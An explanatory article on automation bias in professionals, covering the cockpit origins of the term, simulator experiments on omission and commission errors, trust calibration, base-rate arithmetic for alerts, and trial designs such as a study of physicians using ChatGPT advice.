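# Automation bias and over-trust in templates, summaries and algorithmic scores among professionals

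## What automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads people to overlook what the system fails to detect and to follow its output when it is wrong. Psychologists working with NASA named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and their cockpit computers. Researchers have since described it among radiologists, missile crews and people who write with chatbots. In each setting, people use a decision aid, meaning any system that gives a professional an alert, finding, recommendation, score or draft but leaves the decision to them.

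An invented case shows how automation bias happens. A man of sixty comes to a clinic with a jaw ache that has come and gone for two weeks, mostly when he climbs stairs. He thinks a tooth is causing it. Jaw pain that comes on with exertion can be a sign of heart disease, though an unusual one. The clinic's software screens each patient's record for signs of heart trouble and shows a red banner when it finds them. It looks mainly for chest pain, which the man doesn't have, so no banner appears.

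Suppose the doctor sees the clear screen, assumes the man's heart is fine and sends him to a dentist. She could have asked when the pain comes on and ordered heart tests. She has made an omission error, meaning she missed a problem because the aid did not flag it.

A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Suppose a clinic's diagnostic program displays "dental abscess" and the name of an antibiotic for a man whose teeth and gums are healthy. The doctor makes a commission error if she prescribes the antibiotic without looking in his mouth, or if she looks, finds nothing wrong, and prescribes it anyway.

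A doctor can also use these programs well. If she knows that the banner depends on chest pain, she knows that its absence means little for a man who complains about his jaw, and she asks about the stairs. If the banner does appear while she is considering a dental problem, she goes back to the history, sees that the banner fits it, and changes her mind. This is also correct use, and it is why clinics buy such software.

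### The definition and its origin in the cockpit

By the mid-1990s an airliner's flight management computer could fly the aircraft, work out fuel-efficient routes, diagnose faults and recommend responses. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, wrote that a pilot and such a computer should ideally make a high-performing team. In practice, they found, the aids often short-circuited the decision-making of even very experienced people. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for automation to reduce human error, but Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, pointed out that it might create new types of error instead of simply removing the old ones. For example, a pilot who relies on a monitor may overlook a failing engine because the monitor gave no warning.

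Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, coined the term. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes their definition, in which automation bias means treating the machine's signals as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A doctor shows automation bias by looking at the banner instead of taking a full history, but not by using the banner as extra evidence alongside the history.

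In *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also apply the term to the omission and commission errors that result from the shortcut. People in flight simulators made errors of both kinds. Which meaning a study uses affects what it can detect. A doctor who always accepts the software's output without checking it makes no mistakes on days when the software is right, so an observer who counts mistakes will not notice the habit. It seems safest to define automation bias as using an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, and making errors as a result.

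Commission errors cover two different kinds of conduct. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call it weak automation bias when someone does not consult easily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when someone knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as close to negligence. They attribute the strong form to excessive trust, with the person deferring to the machine as a higher authority.

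They also count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. If nothing available to the doctor had pointed away from an abscess, her wrong prescription would be an error but not a sign of bias. They also exclude mistakes made under an unreasonable workload. These conditions are demanding, and researchers still argue over whether the concept is sound, but its core has carried over to other fields. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and applies it to AI diagnosis and chatbots much as Mosier and Skitka applied it to cockpits.

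### Use, misuse and disuse

People can also rely on a machine too little. In 1997 the researchers Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that cover both too much and too little reliance. "Use" is an operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions; the word implies no bad intent. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of frequent false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the person who does the rest of it, and they argued that this can encourage both misuse and disuse.

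Dzindolet and colleagues judge whether people rely too much on an aid by comparing them with a rational decision maker, who relies on it when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. By that standard, a bad outcome does not prove misuse. A doctor who follows an excellent program will sometimes make a mistake by following it, but she may still have been right to do so, given the program's accuracy, her own accuracy, and what checking would have required.

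The same group reports experiments in which people trusted an automated aid too much in one version of a task and too little in a nearly identical one. Participants looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. In one experiment, a "contrast detector" showed its answer before they gave theirs. They misjudged 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, and describing it as 60%, 75% or 90% accurate made no difference. In companion studies, participants saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers.

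Dzindolet and colleagues rightly call this evidence indirect, since one experiment counted errors and the others recorded a bet. Still, it suggests that timing matters. People gave the device's answer too much weight when they saw it first, and too little when they already had their own answer to defend.

### Trust, reliance and complacency

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance. Explaining automation bias by saying that people trust machines too much conflates the two. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an aid will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine, because time, effort and workload also affect it. A doctor may think poorly of the clinic's software and still accept its suggestion at six in the evening with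 nine patients waiting.

Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an aid and how accurate the aid is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's accuracy overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that trust can be more or less specific, applying to the whole system or to one of its functions. Calibration therefore depends on the aid's accuracy on the cases at hand. A doctor whose trust in the heart software matches its average performance still overtrusts it for the man with the aching jaw, because it handles cases like his badly.

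Used loosely, "reliance" covers both acting when a warning appears and holding back when the system is silent. In a narrower sense, which comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), reliance means only holding back, and acting on a warning is called compliance. Too much compliance produces commission errors, and too much reliance in the narrower sense produces omission errors.

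Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, usually while busy with other tasks. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course. Automation bias, by contrast, is a failure in how someone reaches a decision. The two overlap when a person misses something because an aid gave no alert, and Jovchevski and colleagues think that weak automation bias and complacency have much in common. But automation bias does not require divided attention. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found it in people who had only one task, such as reading a heart tracing with computer assistance.

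### How much an alert or a silence is worth

Whether a person should believe an alert depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the aid flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of screened people who have the problem. Suppose the clinic's software has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and it screens 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have heart disease.

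| | Banner | No banner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No heart disease | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 banners are correct, or about 16%. The general formula for that share, the positive predictive value, is

sensitivity × base rate ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

which here comes to 0.018 ÷ 0.116. If the same software screened a group in which 200 of every 1,000 had heart disease, 180 of its 260 banners would be correct, or 69%. Nothing about the software has changed. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to this arithmetic: designers decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses without considering how rare the problem is, and the users stop listening.

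The absence of a banner looks far more reliable in the table than its presence. Of the 884 patients without a banner, 882 are free of heart disease, or 99.8% (the negative predictive value). But 98% of all the patients were free of it to begin with, so the absence of a banner adds less information than the 99.8% suggests. That percentage is also an average over every kind of patient. The software may miss nearly all the patients whose heart disease appears as jaw pain.

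In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance only on how often the system is right when it gives no alert. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), tested this with 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. Before each image, a red cue indicated "threat" or a green cue indicated "no threat". Compliance with red cues stayed about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But false alarms reduced reliance on green cues as well as compliance with red ones. When a quarter of the red cues were false, the students gave the green cues no weight, although these were right 90% of the time.

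The students would also have scored better if they had always followed the cue instead of combining it with their own judgment of the images, which is under-reliance. But half of the images in this experiment contained the target, a far higher base rate than most professionals encounter.

### Five forms of output

The aids discussed so far have mostly been alarms, but professionals also receive prepared judgements as recommendations, scores, summaries and templates. Some of these take much more effort to check than others. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

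A warning shows that a case meets a condition set in the software. It usually doesn't show how close the case was to the threshold, and it gives no sign of problems the condition doesn't cover. A doctor can check a warning fairly easily by looking up the reading that triggered it. When no warning appears, she can check that nothing was missed only by doing the whole search herself, without the software's help.

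A recommendation gives an answer, such as a diagnosis or a dose, and tends to leave out the alternatives and the reasons. To check it, professionals have to form an independent opinion, which is harder after seeing the answer. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the person's analysis. The order of a list can also act as a recommendation. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines flight approaching Cali, Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer and took the first match on the list. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, that beacon was at Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon afterwards flew into a mountain.

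A risk score gives the professional a number, such as a 7% chance that a patient will have a heart attack within the month. The estimate is based on people who resemble the patient on the model's inputs. It doesn't reflect anything else about him, and it is often presented without its uncertainty. A doctor can check the inputs and consider whether she knows relevant facts that the model leaves out, but she cannot verify the 7% from one patient, who will either have a heart attack or not. Verifying it requires outcome records for many people with the same score, which a hospital or agency has to collect.

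Summaries are hard to check because they don't show what they leave out. If a summary of ten years of clinical notes or a stack of intelligence reports contains a false statement, the reader can look it up in the source. But a reader can discover that a clinical summary omits the one line about pain on the stairs only by reading the original notes, which uses up the time the summary saved.

A template is a prepared form or text that determines which items people record and may fill in some of them by default. A template for toothache might have boxes for swelling and fever but none for pain on exertion. It might also include the words "heart sounds normal" before anyone has listened to the patient's heart. To check it, the doctor has to compare every prefilled line with what she did and think about what the form leaves out.

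Calling trust in a template "automation bias" extends the term. Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, and a blank form does none of these. Some committee chose its boxes, and a paper version would have the same gaps. Default text comes a little closer, but it doesn't involve a machine assessing the patient either. The extension is reasonable for describing behaviour, because a doctor who fills in the boxes and stops has let a prepared output replace her own search. Applying the cockpit findings to templates is less safe. Pilots used a device that responded to events, and they could adjust their trust in it based on its record of being right or wrong, whereas a form makes no judgements and so has no such record.

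## Missed failures and wrong instructions in flight simulators

Much of the evidence on automation bias in cockpits comes from flight simulators, where researchers can make an aid fail and count what people miss. That count means little without a comparison group, because people with no aid might have missed the same things. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) included such a group.

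### Eighty students and a hundred events

In an experiment Skitka describes in her report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a NASA program that imitates an airline pilot's steering and monitoring work. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on their aircraft's symbol, which needed the most constant attention. They also followed the aircraft on a map and pressed the matching button when it passed a red or blue marker. Finally, they watched a set of gauges. When a pointer moved into the red zone, they pressed that gauge's button, but if three did so together, they pressed a reset button instead.

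Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended a response. Over the eight flights, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka calls it 94% reliable on each count, so it was right on 88 events. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Afterwards, everyone in the aided group remembered that the gauges had been accurate. So a student who saw the aid and a gauge disagree had no good reason to follow the aid.

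Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka counted any response as a detection, even a press of the wrong button, so these omission errors were complete failures to react.

Commission errors were more common. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. About 23% followed all six, and only one student followed none. The unaided group had no aid to follow, so it offers no comparison for these errors.

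### Why the aided group still scored higher

According to the 1999 paper's abstract, participants without the aid did better on a monitoring task. In Skitka's report, however, the aided group had more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68. Both can be true because they count different events. The middle row of this table is her totals minus her averages for the 88 ordinary events.

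| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid helped the students on the many events it handled correctly and hurt them on the few it didn't. The total across all events suggests that they were better off with it, even though its failures alone would suggest that they were better off without it.

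Adding up the errors treats them all as equally serious. The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about 6, so it did more harm than good if each error it caused was more than roughly 1.8 times as serious as each one it prevented. In this experiment, both kinds of error were missed markers and gauge readings. In a real aircraft, the events that a warning system fails to catch may be the unusual and dangerous ones.

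The figure of 1.8 is rough because the unaided students' scores are a little odd. They were right on almost 99% of the twelve events but only 82% of the other 88, although without an aid they couldn't have told the two sets apart. Scoring may explain part of this, because if a wrong instruction reported trouble on a normal gauge, an unaided student could get that event right by doing nothing.

Skitka points out that the aided group performed almost exactly at the aid's level of 88%. The students got about five events wrong that the aid got right, and got between five and six right where the aid failed. These differences nearly cancel out, so the similar scores don't mean that the students simply copied the aid.

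Her report also mistakenly gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%. Missing 2.44 out of six is an error rate of 41%, or 59% accuracy. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the 1999 paper in March 2000, gives the error rates as 41% for unannounced events and 65% for wrong instructions.

### A false fire warning

Students working for course credit have little at stake, so it matters whether professional pilots make the same errors. Mosier and colleagues tested this in their 1998 study with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In the study's best-known event, described in Aviation Today, the pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While they prepared, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine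 fire. During the flight, the alerting system gave a false fire warning.

Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule and had heard about the other indicators shortly before the flight, so ignorance does not explain what they did. It is also hard to learn from the pilots what happened, because Mosier and colleagues found that they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

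*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which compared pilots who had a decision aid with a group that had none as they dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid than with no aid, but fewer with an inaccurate one, mainly because they followed its recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. The pilots showed the same pattern of gains and losses as the participants in the student experiment.

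### Divided attention

One explanation for the missed events is that people who are busy with other tasks stop checking what has been automated. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

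People detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the automation was reliable.

The second result is good evidence that competing tasks matter, because it shows that the failures were not simply hard to see. The first is harder to interpret. Some people in the constant condition had automation that was constantly poor, so trust in accurate automation cannot fully explain the result. Perhaps a system seems safe to leave alone when its performance is steady, whether good or poor, while changing performance prompts people to keep checking. Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, which some critics consider a circular explanation.

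Skitka's students were also doing several things at once, so divided attention could explain their omission errors. But the aid doesn't seem to have reduced their workload. Students with the aid found the session as difficult as those without it, reported the same effort and steered no better, even if they were paying less attention to the gauges.

Competing tasks cannot explain every case, since people with a single task also show automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer aids in pathology, draws on Lyell and Coiera's review to suggest that the difficulty of verifying an output may contribute. It describes the evidence on time pressure as similarly unsettled, with effects that may depend on the task.

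### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

The simulator experiment recorded which buttons students pressed but not what they saw, so it can't show whether those who followed a wrong instruction had failed to look at the gauge or had looked and discounted it. Skitka therefore ran three further studies with written scenarios that showed people the computer's advice and the gauge readings together. The bias should disappear in these studies if it comes from not looking at the gauges, but persist if people discount gauges when a computer disagrees.

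In the first study, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft that had just made a loud bang and begun to smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down. The gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges and an airport either near or far. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges.

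The average was 0.01, so the group as a whole had no preference for the computer. But the most common individual averages were about −0.33 and +0.33, which means that some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. When one source was more reliable, the large majority of choices followed it, wherever the airport was.

The other two studies tested whether commission errors might come instead from a preference for action and have little to do with computers. Automated aids usually recommend action, while the gauges that contradict them usually imply that nothing needs doing. In the second scenario, 69 students imagined driving home late at night. For half of them, the car's computer warned of engine trouble while the gauges were normal, and for the other half it was the other way round. In the third, 61 students played a shift supervisor at a nuclear power plant where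 the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating.

Again the students showed no overall preference for the computer, averaging −0.01 in the car study and 0.04 in the reactor study. But they tended to follow whichever source indicated that action was needed. In the reactor study their average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. They also considered the risks. Drivers favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood but lost that preference in a dangerous one, and supervisors leaned more strongly towards a shutdown if an overheating reactor could release radiation.

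Skitka concludes that commission errors, like omission errors, come mainly from a failure to look. The scenarios support this only in part. They show that people can weigh a computer against a gauge sensibly when given both readings and a percentage for each, but a pilot has to seek out the readings and isn't shown the percentages. The preference for action may also help explain responses to the false fire warning, since shutting down an engine can feel like the cautious choice when the alternative is to let it burn. But in the questionnaire, the pilots judged it safer to keep the engine running when there were no other signs of fire, which counts against this explanation.

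Better evidence comes from experiments that recorded what people looked at. Manzey and colleagues used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an aid diagnosed faults. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. They summarise earlier studies with essentially the same task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those people did so without viewing all the readings needed to check it, though a minority had viewed them all.

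Failing to look seems to be the main cause of commission errors, but it isn't the only one. From their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues identify three causes: incomplete checking, deliberately discounting the contrary readings, and a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people call up the contrary information without taking it in. Because of that last possibility, making people open the right screen may not be enough to cure the bias.

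### The effort of checking and correcting

Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, and that a computer which is usually right makes the short cut more appealing. On this account, people skip checks to save effort, even when a check takes only a click or a glance and they have the time and attention for it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, is the largest experiment on effort. It asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen attributed its figure to an AI, but the researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. In one version, workers only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong. In the other, they also had to enter the correct values.

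The extra work led workers to make fewer corrections, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the workers. The requirement seems to have made people more willing to accept a suggestion, right or wrong. Having to look for the correct value may also have shown some workers that the AI's figure was right. The drop in corrections is therefore less alarming than it looks on its own, at least for a task with four wrong figures and three right ones. The same shift would do real damage where missing an error is much worse than making a needless correction.

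Workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Workers who missed these errors may have tried hard but lacked the knowledge. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

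Beck and colleagues found that offering half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. The bonus should have helped if saving effort were the cause, but they suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach.

A comparison across studies supports effort as an explanation more strongly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found automation bias used workers from Amazon's online task market, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Three studies in which experts did a version of their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four studies that found none all used experts on suitable tasks. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to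 check may explain much of the effect. However, experts also differ from online workers in knowledge, and the pilots who shut down an engine were experts doing something very close to their real work.

### Belief in the machine and shared responsibility

People can evidently over-rely on a computer even when they underestimate its accuracy. On average, Skitka's students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for each. Their estimates were close to the share of events that the unaided students got right. They therefore did not fit the common assumption that people follow computers because they think computers are cleverer than they are.

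Within the group, students' opinions of the aid were correlated with their errors. Students who believed it made their responses more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.59). Students who thought the aid had given many wrong instructions made fewer of both (−0.35 and −0.44). Skitka draws the opposite conclusion from this last pair in her text, but the minus signs in her table support the reading given here. The students' performance could easily have shaped their opinions, since a student who notices the aid's mistake avoids an error and also thinks less of the aid.

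Beck and colleagues reduced that problem by measuring attitudes to AI a week before the task. Workers who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitude was a stronger predictor than age or sex. However, only 1,230 of the workers had completed the survey, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect how they read a table.

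Experience with the particular machine matters too, but studies differ on how. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of good performance. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no effect on how workers treated the next seven. The two results may be compatible, because workers who failed to notice the three early errors had no reason to think worse of the AI.

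The remaining explanation is that people treat the machine as a colleague and leave part of the job to it. Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people make less effort in a group than alone; people clap less loudly in a crowd, for example. Skitka and her co-authors proposed that working with a computer can have the same effect. In her experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66, the highest correlation she reports). However, they answered this question after the flights, so they may only have been describing what they had just done.

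Mosier and colleagues tried to change pilots' sense of responsibility directly by making some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This finding came from an analysis done after the fact, and the link may exist because conscientious pilots both feel more responsible and check more. The social loafing explanation also doesn't predict how a human teammate would affect errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, adding a second crew member did not reduce them.

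### A model built on attention

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately when Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both bodies of work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. When manual tasks compete for attention, people give less of it to whatever the automation is handling. If the automation is a monitor, they miss its failures. If it is a decision aid, they accept its output because they don't look for contradicting evidence, or look at it without taking it in.

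In their model, how far attention drifts depends on the person, the situation and the automation, and on how these interact over time. Most of the findings above fit this model. Attitudes to machines and a sense of responsibility belong to the person, competing tasks to the situation, and both the consistency of the automation's reliability and the effort needed to check its output to the automation.

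In their 2012 paper, Manzey and colleagues describe the interaction over time as a feedback loop driven by a person's own experience with an aid. Suppose a pilot skips a check and the aid turns out to be right. She has saved a few seconds and lost nothing, so the next check is easier to skip. If she notices a failure, she becomes much more reluctant to skip the next check. But a failure she doesn't notice affects her the same way a success does. Because omission errors are by definition the ones people don't notice, the habit can survive a fair number of them.

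The review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not overcome complacency. That fits the pilots' response to the false fire warning. The model's inventors offer it as a framework for further research. It identifies the factors that matter but does not predict how many errors a given pilot will make with a given aid. It explains commission errors well when a person never opened the right gauge, or glanced at it without registering the reading. It explains them less well when a person reads the gauge, understands that it contradicts the computer and follows the computer anyway, because that person paid attention but weighed the evidence wrongly.

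## How automation bias differs from ordinary human error

People misread gauges, forget steps and settle on wrong diagnoses even when no computer is involved. Calling an error automation bias therefore means claiming that the aid caused it, and that the person would have done better without the aid's answer or the reassurance of seeing no alert. That claim needs more evidence than the fact that a computer was present.

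### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by where they go wrong. In slips and lapses, the plan is good but the person fails to carry it out. A slip is an unintended action, such as pressing the button next to the right one, and a lapse is a forgotten step. In a mistake, the person does what she planned, but the plan doesn't suit the situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe procedure, usually without any wish to cause harm.

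Most automation errors are mistakes in Reason's sense. The doctor who sees no banner and sends a man with heart disease to the dentist correctly carries out a faulty plan. Other automation errors involve violations, slips or lapses. A doctor who knows she must examine a patient before prescribing, but accepts the program's suggestion without doing so because nine people are waiting, commits a violation as well as a mistake. A pilot who calls up a reading that contradicts the automation but doesn't take it in has made something closer to a slip. Someone who relies on an alarm to remind her of a step, and forgets the step when the alarm doesn't sound, has had a lapse.

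Reason's four types describe how an act went wrong, while automation bias describes what led the person to it, so one error can fall under both and automation bias is not a fifth type. An error can also involve a computer without involving automation bias. For example, a pharmacist who means to click "5 mg" but clicks "50 mg" has made a slip without being misled by any output.

### Two tests and the experiments they need

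Two tests help to separate automation bias from other errors. The first, the no-aid test, is whether the same person would have erred on the same case without the aid. If so, the aid didn't cause the error. The second, the colleague test, is whether the same wrong advice would have misled her as much if it had come from a colleague. If so, the advice caused the error, but not because it came from a machine.

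Nobody can watch one doctor treat the same patient at the same moment both with and without an aid, so researchers compare groups, which they call the arms of a trial. The no-aid test needs three arms working on the same cases: one with no advice, one with right advice and one with wrong advice. The difference between wrong advice and no advice is the harm, and the difference between right advice and no advice is the benefit. A trial that leaves out the no-advice arm measures only the two added together:

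accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = benefit of right advice + harm of wrong advice.

Skitka's student experiment had an unaided group for this reason. An earlier study by Mosier and colleagues, from 1992, shows how much the baseline can matter. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, 75% of pilots in a simulated engine fire followed an automated checklist's incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Perhaps a quarter of the pilots would therefore have shut down the wrong engine anyway, and the automated checklist accounts for the other 50 percentage points or so.

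The colleague test must give people advice with the same wording, timing and claimed accuracy, but tell some that it comes from software and others that it comes from a colleague. Each label must appear on both correct and incorrect advice, because otherwise a group that ignored the software entirely would seem resistant to its errors. An experiment that runs both tests therefore needs five groups: one that gets no advice, and four that get either correct or incorrect advice under one of the two labels.

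Changing only the source of a finding is difficult. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tried to do this in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, using AI agents, which are models that read medical images and can use other software. After an agent answered a question correctly, it received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The strongest model gave up its correct answer in 1 of 13 cases after the tool's finding and in 10 of 13 after the radiologist's.

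However, the agent received the radiologist's sentence automatically, as ordinary text, but received the tool's finding as data and only if it called the tool. In 7 of 15 cases, one model didn't call the tool and so never saw the false finding. Roy and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gap to the label. Experiments on people can have the same problem, for example if the "AI" advice is a coloured box on the screen and the "colleague's" advice is a typed note.

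### Counting harmful and beneficial switches

Researchers can also ask people to answer, show them the advice and let them answer again. A harmful switch is a change from a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing an aid's output. The harmful switch rate is

correct first answers changed to wrong ones after wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice.

Roy and colleagues call this measure the "commission-error rate". Its counterpart, the beneficial switch rate, is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving accurate advice. In the invented example below, doctors read 1,000 X-rays. Their first answers are right 75% of the time, and the software is right 80% of the time.

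| First answer | Advice | Cases | Answers changed | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | 0 | |
| Right | Wrong | 150 | 30 become wrong | 20% (harmful) |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 100 become right | 50% (beneficial) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 | |

The software helped overall, raising the doctors' right answers from 750 to 820. The 30 harmful switches make up 20% of the cases in which one could happen but only 3% of all cases, so readers need to know which rate a paper is reporting. The net effect also depends on the software's accuracy. If it were right only half the time and the doctors kept the same habits, they would make 75 harmful switches and about 63 beneficial ones, and would do better without it.

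This design also has weaknesses. The experiments with the camouflaged soldier suggest that committing to an answer may protect people from the advice that follows, so switch rates may understate the harm done by software that shows its answer first. People also change their minds without advice, and measuring how often requires a group that answers twice unaided. Switch rates also leave out the cases in the table's last row, where the doctor is wrong and the software agrees with her.

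### The trial of AI-trained physicians

A much-discussed trial of automation bias in medicine had no group without access to AI. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and could also use the usual reference works.

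Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For each physician's preferred diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

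Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. But a physician who caught one error might have begun to distrust the good recommendations too, in which case 28 points is too high for the flawed cases alone.

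The trial is good evidence that the advice changed physicians' conclusions. It isn't evidence that they would have done better without ChatGPT, because the comparison group had correct advice. If physicians working alone would have preferred the right diagnosis 76% of the time, the mixture of good and bad advice did no overall harm, and nearly the whole gap between the groups is the benefit of error-free advice. If they would have done so 85% of the time, the mixture lowered their accuracy by about 9 points and error-free advice raised it by 5 or 6. The results are consistent with both possibilities. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, specifies only two arms, so there is no unaided group to show which is correct.

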